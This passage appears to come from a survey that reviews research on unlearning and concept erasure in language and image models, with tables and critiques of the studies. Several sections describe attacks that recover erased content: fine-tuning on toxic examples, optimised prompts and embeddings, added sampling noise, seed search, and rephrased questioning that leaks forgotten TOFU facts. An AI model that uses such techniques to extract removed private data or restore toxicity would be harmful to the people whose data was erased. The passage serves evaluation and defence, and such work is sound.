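Toxic language is harder to define for unlearning. Insults and threats can appear in text on any subject, so no collection of papers covers them, and pushing all their activations to a random vector would damage ordinary sentences that share most of the same words. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations of harmless text as the target instead of a random vector.

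Their method, REPO, learns from 24,576 prompts, each with a harmless and a toxic continuation. A small network, the discriminator, reads the activation of each token at the model's last layer and estimates the probability $q$ that it comes from a toxic continuation. The discriminator trains to get this right, and the language model trains at the same time to make it fail:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{disc}}, \qquad \min_{\theta_d}\; L_{\text{disc}}$$

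Here $\theta$ stands for the language model's weights and $\theta_d$ for the discriminator's. For a token from a toxic continuation, the discriminator's loss is $-\log q$. If it assigns 90% probability to the correct label, the loss is 0.11. If the activations contain no useful information, its best prediction is 50%, and the loss is 0.69. Training pushes the language model toward producing such uninformative activations. The retain loss measures, token by token, how far the model's predictions on harmless continuations have drifted from the original model's. It prevents the model from simply making all activations equally useless.

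The last layer is a sensible place for this because the model computes its next-token scores directly from that layer's activations. If the activations midway through an insult match those midway through a polite sentence, the model predicts the same next words for both, so it is no more likely to continue the insult than the polite sentence.

Sepahvand and colleagues tested REPO on 1,199 prompts that tend to draw toxic replies. An automatic detector scored each reply from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that a reader would find it toxic. They then tried to restore the toxicity in three ways: training the unlearned model on ten toxic examples, which assumes that the attacker can change the weights; using prompts optimised with access to the activations of both the original and the unlearned model; and altering the activations while the model runs. The table gives average scores for GPT-2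 Medium, which scored 0.513 before unlearning.

| Method | After unlearning | After further training | With optimised prompts | With altered activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPO | 0.206 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.308 |
| DPO | 0.224 | 0.357 | 0.660 | 0.315 |
| NPO | 0.230 | 0.377 | 0.347 | 0.335 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.332 | 0.678 | 0.393 | 0.335 |
| RMU | 0.363 | 0.463 | 0.389 | 0.525 |

REPO has the lowest score in every column, but the margin varies. Optimised prompts had almost no effect on it, while with altered activations it did barely better than DPO. Its lead after further training is partly due to its lower starting score, since training added 0.088 to REPO's score and 0.100 to RMU's.

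The results were stronger on Gemma 2B, the largest model in the study. REPO lowered its toxicity score from 0.486 to 0.215. The score rose to 0.257 after further training and to 0.217 under each of the other two attacks. With RMU, ten toxic examples made Gemma 2B more toxic (0.579) than it had been before unlearning. REPO did not lower the model's MMLU score, which was only 42% to begin with.

Judging each token separately and using a two-layer discriminator both contributed to this. A version that averaged activations over short segments also applied its changes to harmless words and gave a worse balance between toxicity and general ability. On GPT-2 Small, toxicity was 0.240 with a one-layer discriminator and 0.191 with a two-layer one.

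That last comparison also suggests a limit, because REPO removes only what its discriminator can detect, and a larger network might find traces of toxicity that a small one misses. The partial recovery after ten examples also suggests that some traces may remain. Sepahvand and colleagues' figures support the claim that REPO suppresses the features behind toxic text more deeply than the alternatives do, but not their claim that it erases them. They have not tested it on chatbots or on models as large as those companies deploy.

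### Knowledge and toxicity call for different losses

In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) argue that hazardous knowledge and toxic language work differently inside a model and need different training, which may explain why RMU performs poorly on toxicity. They tested their claim on four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

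For knowledge, they kept RMU's random target but replaced both distances with cosines, so only the direction of an activation counts. They also adjusted the weight $\alpha$ automatically during training, because the best value varied widely between models. To compare methods, they multiplied a score for forgetting by a score for general ability, after correcting each for guessing. For example, 40% on WMDP gives a forgetting score of 1 − (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.80. With 60% on MMLU, general ability is (0.60 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.47, and the product is 0.37.

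The new version did better than ordinary RMU on Mistral (0.43 against 0.40), Olmo 3 (0.35 against 0.28) and Qwen2.5 (0.33 against 0.30). On Llama 3.1 it scored zero, so the model's general knowledge must have fallen to the level of guessing. Ordinary RMU scored 0.29 on Llama 3.1, no better than the model before unlearning. A developer therefore could not apply either version to a new model without checking the results.

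Applied to toxicity, the same loss reduced it by only 2–3%. Atil and colleagues therefore wrote another. They train a simple classifier at each of several layers to recognise toxic text. The classifier's weights give a direction $w_i$ for toxicity at layer $i$, and training removes the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$L_{\text{toxic}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i}\big(h_i(x)\cdot w_i\big)^2\right]$$

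Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation for the last token of a toxic text $x$. If $w_i$ is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 4) adds 5² = 25 to the loss and (4, −3) adds nothing. This loss penalises only the toxic component, whereas circuit breakers turn the whole activation away from its old direction. Training with this loss cut toxicity by 6–24%, depending on the model.

Disrupting a model's representation of toxicity requires changing several layers, because the direction that represents it differs between layers. In Llama 3.1, the directions at two different layers usually had a cosine similarity below 0.5, though they were more alike near the end of the network. Changing one or two layers had almost no effect. Changing three or more worked better on average, especially when they included middle and late layers. The main experiments changed nine layers spread across the whole network.

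For knowledge, Atil and colleagues rely on others' earlier finding that information about the subject of a sentence is strongest in early layers and information about the object in early to middle ones. The methods that work best on knowledge are consistent with this finding. RMU performed best at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B and ELM's adapters at early layers, whereas REPO intervenes at the last layer. A 2024 study by Andrew Lee and co-authors likewise traced toxic output mainly to late feed-forward layers. It also found that DPO leaves the toxic directions in the weights and only steers activations around them, which would explain why DPO's effect on toxicity is easy to undo.

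The evidence for separate objectives is suggestive but inconclusive. The toxicity loss differs from the knowledge loss in its target and in the number and position of its layers, so the comparison does not show which difference matters most. Atil and colleagues also did not try the toxicity loss on hazardous knowledge. In Sepahvand and colleagues' experiments, RMU lowered toxicity scores by 29% for GPT-2 Medium and 27% for Gemma 2B, far more than 2–3%, though with different models and a different detector. A loss designed for knowledge can evidently reduce toxicity in some models, but on GPT-2 it did so by making replies to toxic prompts largely unintelligible.

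## What else the model loses

Erasing "cat" from an image generator should also remove kittens and tabbies but leave tigers and cheetahs alone. Many methods erase too little and too much at once, so the prompt "kitten" may still produce a cat while "tiger" no longer produces a tiger.

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) measured both errors on more than 100 concepts, grouped with related ones. After erasing each concept, they prompted the model with its name, paraphrases of it and similar concepts that the model should still have been able to draw. They then used CLIP to classify the images. The table gives average recognition rates, in per cent, for ten objects that have look-alikes.

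| Method | Erased object | Paraphrases | Look-alikes to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86.5 | 90.2 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 41.8 | 68.3 | 82.7 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 50.5 | 65.9 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 37.7 | 66.4 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 20.0 | 65.4 |

UCE leaves the look-alikes almost intact, but most paraphrases still produce the removed concept. Receler, which trains small add-on modules against prompts designed to bring the concept back, blocks most paraphrases but also removes about a quarter of the look-alikes. It did worse on painters, where recognition of similar artists fell from 69.0% to 22.8%. Methods that needed a substitute for the removed concept were given the empty prompt. Bui and colleagues found that this does more damage than substituting a closely related concept, so some of these methods could probably do better.

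Bui and colleagues also found that erasing one category can harm a second more than erasing the second harms the first.

### When one concept contains others

*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) introduces SEE, a benchmark built around hierarchies of concepts, such as vehicle, car and red car. It covers 79 everyday objects in 11 categories, including vehicles, food and furniture. Each prompt names an object and may specify its size, colour and material. Each attribute has three options and can also be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object and 5,056 in total. Erasing "car" should remove every red, small or metallic car and leave buses unchanged.

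The researchers applied six methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated four images per prompt. On prompts for the erased concept and its variants, CLIP still found the concept in 23% of images with RECE, the most thorough method, and in 34% with SPM, the least thorough. On prompts for other concepts, accuracy fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the other five. The models could more often still draw variants further from the erased phrase, and among other concepts, accuracy fell most for those closest to it. For example, a model with "bird" erased still drew red birds, while one with "blue couch" erased could no longer draw a blue chair.

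Erasing a whole category barely worked. After UCE erased "vehicle", prompts for cars, bicycles and their variants still produced a vehicle 94.2% of the time, compared with 95.7% before. In seven of the eleven categories, every method left the rate above 80%. This is probably because these methods act mainly on a name, and "car" has its own embedding, which an edit to "vehicle" may not change.

A developer could try to remove a concept by listing its subtypes and erasing them. When Saha and colleagues erased the 63 variants of "couch" all together, the models still drew couches. Erasing them one at a time worked much better, but some of that gain may come from general damage to the model, because repeated edits also weaken other concepts.

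### Colours, positions and counts

Erasing an object can also cause the model to apply that object's attributes to something else in the prompt. Prompted for a blue couch and a potted plant, a model that has lost "couch" may draw two blue potted plants. In SEE, the unedited model gave the first object's attribute to the second in 35% of images. After erasure, the rate was between 52% (UCE) and 61% (SPM). In one case, attention maps show that after "bench" was erased, the attention for "wooden" moved from the bench to a bird, and the model drew a wooden bird.

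These prompts all named the erased object. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) looked for damage on prompts unrelated to the target. They tested 17 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, from which different methods had erased nudity, on prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog". The table shows, in percentages, how often each method kept nudity out of images for 200 I2P prompts and how far scores on a composition test changed from the original model's.

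| Method | Nudity absent | Colours | Positions | Counting | Average of eight skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 59.0 | −3.2 | +7.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| UCE | 93.5 | −1.6 | −21.6 | −4.1 | +1.2 |
| ACE | 99.5 | −1.7 | −31.2 | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| ESD | 93.0 | −27.2 | −26.3 | −9.7 | −10.5 |
| MACE | 89.5 | −26.2 | −52.5 | −20.2 | −16.6 |
| SalUn | 100 | −66.1 | −75.8 | −51.0 | −48.2 |
| EraseDiff | 100 | −97.1 | −100 | −90.4 | −83.7 |

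Position scores fell most on average, but the original model scored only 0.117 out of 1, so small changes look large. In a second test, ESD's model drew a single requested object correctly 90.3% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the original, but its success with two objects fell from 35.1% to 24.0%.

Stronger erasure did not always mean worse composition in Komaei Koma and colleagues' results, although they describe a consistent trade-off between the two. ACE removed nearly all nudity with no average loss of composition, while MACE removed less than UCE and did far more damage. ACE's losses were closer to the target. When the researchers rewrote the I2P prompts without the nudity, turning "a naked man" into "a man", the score for matching the prompt fell by 14.7% with ACE and only 1.8% with UCE.

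FID, the usual measure of image quality, misses much of this loss because it doesn't measure whether an image matches its prompt, such as whether a banana is green when the prompt asks for a green one. AdvUnlearn, which trains against adversarial prompts, lost 36.6% of its average composition score, yet its FID was 18.5, hardly worse than the original model's 17.9.

### Requests that arrive one after another

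Most of these experiments erase everything at once, but a company would receive requests over months or years. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Lee, Mai and colleagues, 2025) used Concept Ablation to erase 12 styles or 12 objects in sequence. The first erasure went well, but after several more the model was also losing styles and objects that were not meant to be erased, and by the twelfth it could not produce meaningful images.

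Erasing all the concepts together from the original weights did much less harm. The difference was in how far the weights had moved. Each sequential run starts from the previous result and nothing pulls the weights back, so the distance from the original grew with every request. With joint erasure it stayed nearly constant. Lee and colleagues link distance to damage with a bound on the change in the loss $L$ for retained concepts:

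$$|L(\theta) - L(\theta^*)| \le \lVert\nabla L(\theta^*)\rVert\,\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert H\rVert\,\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $H$ for the curvature of the loss around them. In a well-trained model the first term is small, so the bound grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights move. Twelve equal updates in unrelated directions move the weights √12, or about 3.5, times as far as one update, and raise the bound twelvefold. If all twelve pointed the same way, the bound would rise 144-fold. The bound is only an upper limit on the damage, not a prediction of it, but the experiments support the same conclusion.

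Starting again from the original weights at every request would avoid the drift, but would take more computation as the list of requests grows. Penalising the size of each update helps to preserve unrelated concepts, but not those close to the target. To protect these, Lee and colleagues remove the part of each update that lies along directions important to them. If such a direction is (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

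George, Murata and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, try to make every update smaller in the first place. Their method, LACU, handles each request as follows:

1. A language model writes 100 prompts that contain the concept, and ten replacements for each that keep the rest of the scene.
2. A frozen copy of the current image model predicts the noise in the same noisy inputs for a prompt and its replacements. The replacement with the most similar predictions becomes the target.
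3. The same comparison picks the ten related concepts closest to the one being erased.
4. Training moves each prompt towards its target, holds the predictions for the neighbours steady and penalises changes to the weights.

Suppose the prediction is (3, 2) for "apple on a board", (2.8, 2.1) for "peach on a board" and (1, 1) for "orange". The squared distances from the apple prediction are 0.05 and 5, so LACU chooses the peach, and the model has to change much less than it would for the orange. Bui and colleagues found that replacing a concept with a synonym erases it least, so the replacements must leave the concept out entirely. LACU relies on the language model to write replacements that do this.

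George and colleagues erased ten concepts, among them Pikachu, Brad Pitt, bananas and Van Gogh's style, in five orders. A vision-language model judged the images. The original model scored 89% for accuracy. The table's values are also percentages.

| Method | Erased, after 10 | Related kept, after 1 | Related kept, after 10 | Unrelated kept, after 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 97 | 69 | 3 | 2 |
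| UCE | 96 | 65 | 8 | 5 |
| ESD-x | 96 | 55 | 9 | 8 |
| Concept Ablation | 90 | 73 | 34 | 34 |
| Lee and colleagues' projection | 83 | 68 | 61 | 71 |
| LACU | 90 | 84 | 72 | 87 |

Training on neighbours contributed most to preserving related concepts. In a separate run, LACU kept 74% of related concepts after ten erasures, compared with 39% without this training and 61% without the penalty on weight changes. Choosing targets and neighbours by CLIP similarity instead of the model's own predictions also gave 61%. Each request takes about an hour on three H100 graphics cards, and a deployed model might face hundreds or thousands of requests, far more than the ten tested.

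### When a broken model scores well

The first column of that table is misleading on its own, because a model that can't draw anything recognisable also can't draw Pikachu and so scores well on erasure. ANT, another method in the comparison, erased all ten concepts perfectly but kept none of the others.

Models that read both images and text have the same problem. Zeng, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning*, trained such models on 1,000 invented people, each with a generated face, personal details and a medical photograph of an eye. Their benchmark, S-MLLMUn Bench, has questions about private facts ("In which city does this person live?") and separate questions about visible details, such as hair colour. A language model grades the answers from 0 to 10 for accuracy. A further grade, the Meaningful Score, measures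 only whether an answer makes sense, so a clear refusal scores well.

KL Minimization, one of the methods tested, raises the loss on the facts to forget while keeping predictions on a few retained examples close to the original model's. The resulting model answered "The is is is" both when asked where a person lived and when asked about hair colour. This would count as almost perfect forgetting if accuracy on private facts were the only measure. The table shows the grades for LLaVA-OneVision after unlearning 5% of the people.

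| Model | Facts from images, to forget | Facts from images, to keep | Image understanding | Meaningful Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning the profiles | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Before unlearning | 7.5 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| KL Minimization | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| SMFA | 4.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

SMFA, the researchers' own method, starts by training the model to refuse questions about the people to forget. It then trains a second copy of the original on a few examples to keep, and compares the two sets of weight changes. It cancels a forgetting change $f$ if the retaining change $a$ for the same weight has the opposite sign and

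$$|f| > k\rho\,|a|$$

where $\rho$ corrects for the overall size of the two sets and $k$ is 5. With $\rho = 2$ and $a = -0.004$, the threshold is 0.04. The method would cancel a change of +0.06 and keep one of +0.03.

SMFA preserves more than refusal training does, but its forgetting is far from complete. Its grade of 4.7 is about midway between the 7.5 before unlearning and the 1.5 of a model that never saw the profiles. The mask reduces forgetting somewhat. Overlap with the private answers fell from 0.68 to 0.31 without the mask, but only to 0.46 with it. In *删了聊天记录，大模型就真的忘了吗？* (王, 2026), a *China Science Daily* article on whether models forget deleted chats, team leader Zenglin Shi acknowledges that questioning can still draw out some of the data and that answers about images need to improve.

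SMFA did worse in an outside test. *Open-MMUnlearning* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on MLLMU-Bench, a different privacy benchmark. SMFA reduced the model's utility score from 0.421 to 0.148 and came last overall, so its advantage may depend on the data or settings. Gradient ascent finished ahead of SMFA despite a utility of only 0.066, because it had the second-best forgetting score and the best score for resisting recovery. The overall score is a plain average, so strong forgetting can make up for a useless model. The forgetting score is also hard to interpret, because it was nearly the same for the model trained on the profiles (0.687) and one never trained on those to be forgotten (0.696).

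### Features that concepts share

Much of the damage comes from imprecise edits, and more precise methods have reduced it. SafeR-CLIP, for example, recovered part of the accuracy that Safe-CLIP lost. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the model can still lose a neighbouring category even when an edit is restricted to one region of the picture. The edit also has to separate the features particular to the target from those it shares with its neighbours.

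Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, do this with a formula. An earlier method, AdaVD, records the value vector $t$ that the target produces in a cross-attention layer and subtracts that direction from similar vectors during generation. Their method, CARE, also records vectors for $M$ concepts to keep, as the rows of a matrix $B$, and subtracts a different direction:

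$$d = \left(\tfrac{1}{M}B^{T}B + \gamma I\right)^{-1} t$$

Suppose two numbers represent each concept, the first for "cartoon character" and the second for what is specific to Snoopy. Snoopy is (1, 1), and Mickey Mouse, the only concept to keep, is (1, 0). At full strength, AdaVD turns Snoopy into (0, 0) but also moves Mickey to (0.5, −0.5). With $\gamma = 0.5$, CARE's $d$ is (0.67, 2), which is mostly specific to Snoopy. Removing each concept's component along $d$ turns Snoopy into (0.6, −0.2) and Mickey into (0.9, −0.3), so Mickey changes less than half as much as under AdaVD. A larger $\gamma$ brings CARE closer to AdaVD.

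After Snoopy was erased, the FID for pictures of Mickey was 118.0 with MACE, 38.4 with Concept Ablation, 5.7 with AdaVD and 4.4 with CARE. Most of the improvement came with AdaVD, which leaves dissimilar vectors almost unchanged. AdaVD and CARE work only during generation, so they suppress the concept. When both characters were erased, CARE erased Mickey less thoroughly than AdaVD. It lowered the CLIP score for Mickey from 26.6 to 22.6, while AdaVD lowered it to 19.9.

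Choosing a different direction doesn't help when the target and its neighbour depend on the same feature. Van Gogh and Émile Bernard have similar styles, so removing their shared brushwork also makes the model worse at imitating Bernard, while keeping it leaves part of Van Gogh's style in the model. George and colleagues regard this trade-off as inherent wherever the features overlap heavily. They found styles harder to erase cleanly than objects or people because more of the model's other concepts use the same features.

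## Testing for erased knowledge without changing the weights

After a developer erases churches from an image generator, the model may still draw one when someone rewords the prompt, starts from different noise or changes the sampling method. None of these changes trains the model, so it can't have relearned what churches look like. Either the weights still held the information, the input supplied it, or the model produced a church by chance.

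Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by running the same test on a control model that never learned the content. Suppose a test recovers 70% of the erased answers from an unlearned model. If it recovers only 10% from the control, the unlearned model still holds much of the information, but if it recovers 65%, the test mostly measures guessing. On TOFU, this comparison takes little extra work because researchers already train a reference model without the erased authors. For Stable Diffusion, testing whether churches were erased this way would require training a new model on data with no churches. Tests on image generators therefore rely on weaker comparisons.

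### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

An edit can stop a model from drawing churches in two ways, which Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. Bayes' rule shows the difference. Let $P(x)$ be the probability that the model draws image $x$ without a prompt, and $P(c \mid x)$ the probability that $x$ fits the prompt $c$. With the prompt, the model draws $x$ with probability

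$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c \mid x)$$

Avoidance changes the second factor, so the word "church" no longer makes churches more likely, but the model can still draw them. Destruction lowers the first factor, so churches become unlikely whatever the prompt. Suppose 1 in 1,000 unprompted images shows a church, and the word raises this to 900 in 1,000. After avoidance, the rate with the word might be 1 in 1,000, the same as without it. After destruction, it might be 1 in a million with or without the word. A hundred images prompted with "church" would probably include no churches from either model, so this test is unlikely to distinguish them.

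Avoidance is a form of suppression, while destruction is closer to removal. Even so, a model with a low probability of drawing churches may still have traces of them in its weights.

To find out which of the two outcomes existing methods achieve, Lu and colleagues used seven methods to erase 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated more than 100,000 images. The concepts were ten objects, such as churches and parachutes, and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. Two of their tests search for an input that restores the concept, either a new word embedding or a prompt made of ordinary tokens, and need access to the weights. In another, the original model carries out the first 5 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model completes the rest. The simplest test adds extra random noise during generation. The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised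 the erased concept. The last column shows the classifier's accuracy on unrelated concepts.

| Method | Optimised embedding | Optimised prompt | Start from original model | Added noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
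| STEREO | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vectors | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

(STEREO trains the model against inputs that bring the concept back.)

The optimised embedding has the highest recovery rates, but random noise gives stronger evidence that the knowledge is still in the weights. The search for the embedding uses pictures of the concept, so some of the information about churches may come from the embedding itself. Random noise contains no information about churches, so when UCE's model draws a church in 21.9% of cases with added noise, the result must come from the weights or from luck.

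Lu and colleagues ran the noise test several times and kept the image that CLIP rated closest to the concept, so luck could account for some of the recovered images. But they did the same for every method, and STEREO and gradient ascent stayed below 3%. With a standard sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise at each step, the concept came back in 16.9% of images for UCE and 20.4% for ESD-x, compared with almost none under the usual deterministic sampler. The paper also sketches a proof that noise can restore an erased concept, but the proof assumes that some trace of the concept remains in the model, which only the experiments can show.

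The test that starts from the original model's partly denoised image lies somewhere in between. The original model runs the first five denoising steps, which give every edited model the same kind of rough layout. UCE's model turned that layout into the erased concept in 42.7% of cases and gradient ascent's in 1.1%, so the layout alone is not enough to produce the concept. Running ten steps with the original model supplies more of the image, and this raised UCE's rate to 62.1% and STEREO's from 3.2% to 21.2%.

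The control matters in a test where the edited model fills a hole in a picture of the concept. The classifier recognised the concept in 61.7% to 69.1% of the completed pictures for all seven methods, compared with 77.7% for the original model. But the classifier scores the whole picture, including the parts the model did not draw, so a high rate does not by itself show that the model kept the concept. The model edited with gradient ascent scored 61.7% even though it filled the hole with almost nothing meaningful. CLIP scores for the filled area alone separate the methods better. They were 26.9 for UCE, 25.9 for task vectors and 22.7 for STEREO, compared with about 29 for the original model. The model edited with task vectors, which had resisted the optimised embeddings, still completed Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably.

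The published version of the paper adds a test in which a classifier trained to recognise the concept steers the half-finished image. Papernotes' unsigned summary, *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, reports recovery rates of 45.6% for UCE and 3.7% for gradient ascent. Adding noise as well raised UCE's rate to 75.6%, about the same as the original model's accuracy, but gradient ascent's only to 4.1%. The classifier learned from pictures of the concept, so it too brings in some outside information.

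Lu and colleagues also tracked what replaced each concept as the edit grew stronger. Models edited with gradient ascent or task vectors tended to settle on one substitute, as if the prompt still guided them toward the concept and they produced the closest image they could. Models edited with ESD produced widely varied images, which is consistent with the prompt having lost its influence. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this test can be misleading, since avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

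The results suggest that UCE, RECE and both versions of ESD mostly make a model avoid a concept without destroying its knowledge of it, as Lu and colleagues conclude for most existing methods. It is less clear whether gradient ascent and STEREO destroy the knowledge. The tests recovered the erased concept least often from models treated with these two methods, but those models also drew only about half of the unrelated concepts correctly, and a damaged model may fail a recovery test because it draws badly in general. However, a model that still draws half of the unrelated concepts correctly but recovers the erased one in about 1% of cases has lost something specific to that concept, so general damage can't be the whole explanation.

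No method in the table resists all the tests and also leaves other concepts intact. A good result on one test also doesn't predict good results on the others. For example, RECE looks strong against optimised prompts (7.2%) but weak against optimised embeddings (58.2%). In some cases, added noise restored an erased church when optimised prompts and embeddings had both failed.

### Whether finding a seed proves a memory

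*Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, by Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, looks for seeds (grids of starting noise) from which an edited model would reproduce a given picture of the erased concept. The search requires the model's weights, the picture and a caption.

They examined nine methods, including ESD, UCE, SalUn and Concept Ablation, and six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish). Some methods had models for only some of the concepts. The search worked for every method and concept tested. The reconstructions generally reached 25 decibels on a standard scale of pixel accuracy, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the brightness range.

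A seed could reproduce a picture and still be so odd that random sampling would never yield it. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measured how likely the seeds were. For a seed $z$ with $n$ numbers, drawn from a standard normal distribution, the negative log-likelihood is

$$\text{NLL}(z) = \frac{n}{2}\log 2\pi + \frac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2$$

Stable Diffusion's grid has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, and random seeds average about 23,300 on this measure. After a method called EraseDiff erased nudity from a model, the seeds for nude pictures averaged 24,400 and those for ordinary photographs averaged 24,900. These averages are 1,100 and 1,600 above that of random seeds, a ratio of roughly 0.7. Successful erasure should make this ratio large, because it should make the seeds for the erased pictures unlikely, but not the seeds for other pictures. The largest ratio in the study was only 2.49,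 for parachutes after ESD. Many of the edited models scored about the same as the unedited one.

Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the erased information persists and that erasing it fully may be intractable. Their definition of memory makes this conclusion easier to reach, because it covers any image a model can generate, even one it never saw in training. The noise test provides much stronger evidence than this result that the weights store a concept.

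The problem is that the search for a seed starts from the target picture. The seed has as many numbers as the compressed version of the picture, so it could hold the whole picture. In one experiment, an ESD model reproduced the same picture in Van Gogh's style from very different seeds, each derived from an unrelated image, with an average accuracy of 24.7 decibels. Rusanovsky and colleagues see this as many memories of one image. It could equally mean that the denoiser will reproduce almost any picture given the right seed.

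Their likelihood measure does not rule this out because, according to its formula, it depends only on the seed's length. Pure noise and noise with a faint church in it can therefore have the same score. The seeds are also unlikely in absolute terms. Random seeds' scores have a standard deviation of only about 91, so the average seed for a nude picture is about twelve standard deviations from their mean, and random draws would almost never produce one like it.

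A fairer control would search for seeds that reproduce pictures of something the model has never seen, such as a product designed after its training. If the model reproduced those just as well, and from equally likely seeds, the method would not be a test of memory. The study's comparisons with ordinary photographs and with the unedited model can't rule this out, because both involve familiar content. The test also gives an attacker nothing new, since anyone who runs it already has the picture.

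### Questioning a language model in other ways

*Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether persistent questioning could recover a model's knowledge of TOFU's invented authors after unlearning. The researchers trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on all 200 authors and applied six unlearning methods. Two of these leave the weights unchanged and only add text or learned embeddings to the prompt. Both did badly on the standard measures, with a forget quality of 0.006 or less when forgetting 20 authors, so the researchers continued with only the four methods that change the weights.

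For these four methods, they asked the models that had been made to forget two authors 40 questions about those authors, each in eight styles, which gave 320 responses per method. A second language model wrote the questions and reworded those that failed. A third compared each response with the true answer and scored it for leakage from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. The attack needs only the access an ordinary user has.

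| Method | Forget quality | Responses that leaked, average (%) | Range across the eight styles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 47.5–87.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 50.0–85.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 45.0–90.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 70.0–95.0 |

The paper gives a rate of 87.5% for the "unprotected base model", a term it does not define. This is presumably the model trained on all the authors, before any unlearning. If so, the unlearning hardly helped. The team's post on Microsoft's research blog, *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026), presents the study as evidence that information can look forgotten without being hard to recover.

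A model with a forget quality of 0.999 can still leak three quarters of the time, partly because forget quality is a weak test with so few questions. With 40 truth ratios from the unlearned model and 40 from the reference model, the two cumulative distributions have to differ by about 0.3 at some point before forget quality drops below 0.05, so the test could have missed a fairly large difference.

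The leakage rates are also imperfect because the automatic scoring is sometimes wrong. One author checked ten responses without seeing their scores and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In one disagreement, the model had correctly given a writer's identity as LGBTQ+ but scored 0.190, just below the threshold. In another, it had named the wrong genre but scored 0.213, above the threshold. No single threshold would classify both responses correctly, because the wrong answer scored higher than the correct one.

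The third disagreement is more serious. When asked about the parents of the invented novelist Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, SimNPO's model answered that his father was an architect and his mother a journalist. In TOFU, his father is a florist and his mother a game developer. The answer scored 0.739 even though it was entirely false.

Gupta and colleagues defend the judge by noting that its scores correlate strongly (0.92) with ROUGE-L, which measures shared wording. But a judge that rewards familiar phrasing would also correlate with ROUGE-L. The false answer about the parents, for example, contains 11 of the 14 words in the true one, in the same order. The audit can't be used to estimate how often such errors occur, because it covers too few responses and the researchers picked them by hand. The errors nearly cancel out in this sample, where the judge found seven leaks and the annotator found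 six.

Rewording failed questions and asking them again increases false alarms, because the judge has more chances to accept a wrong answer. If the judge accepted one wrong answer in ten, for example, a model that knew nothing would appear to leak knowledge on 41% of questions after five independent attempts at each.

Some of the correct answers are also easy to guess. Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, as his name suggests, and he is male. One question is how a writer's LGBTQ+ identity influenced his work. The annotator counted a reply about identity and diverse characters as a partial leak, though a model could produce most of it from the question alone.

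The paper reports no attack on the reference model, which never saw the two authors and would have served as a control. The researchers had such a model, since forget quality requires one. If its rate had been 60%, unlearning would have brought NPO's rate slightly more than halfway down from 87.5% to that baseline, a much better result than the published comparison suggests.

Guessing can't explain all of the answers, though. NPO's model reproduced, word for word, a long TOFU sentence about how the skills of another writer's parents shaped his style. AltPO's model correctly stated that Al-Kuwaiti had won the Prix Goncourt and reproduced a complete sentence about the other writer's themes. These answers weren't in the prompts, so they must have come from the weights. The study shows that some of the erased text remained in these models, but not how much.

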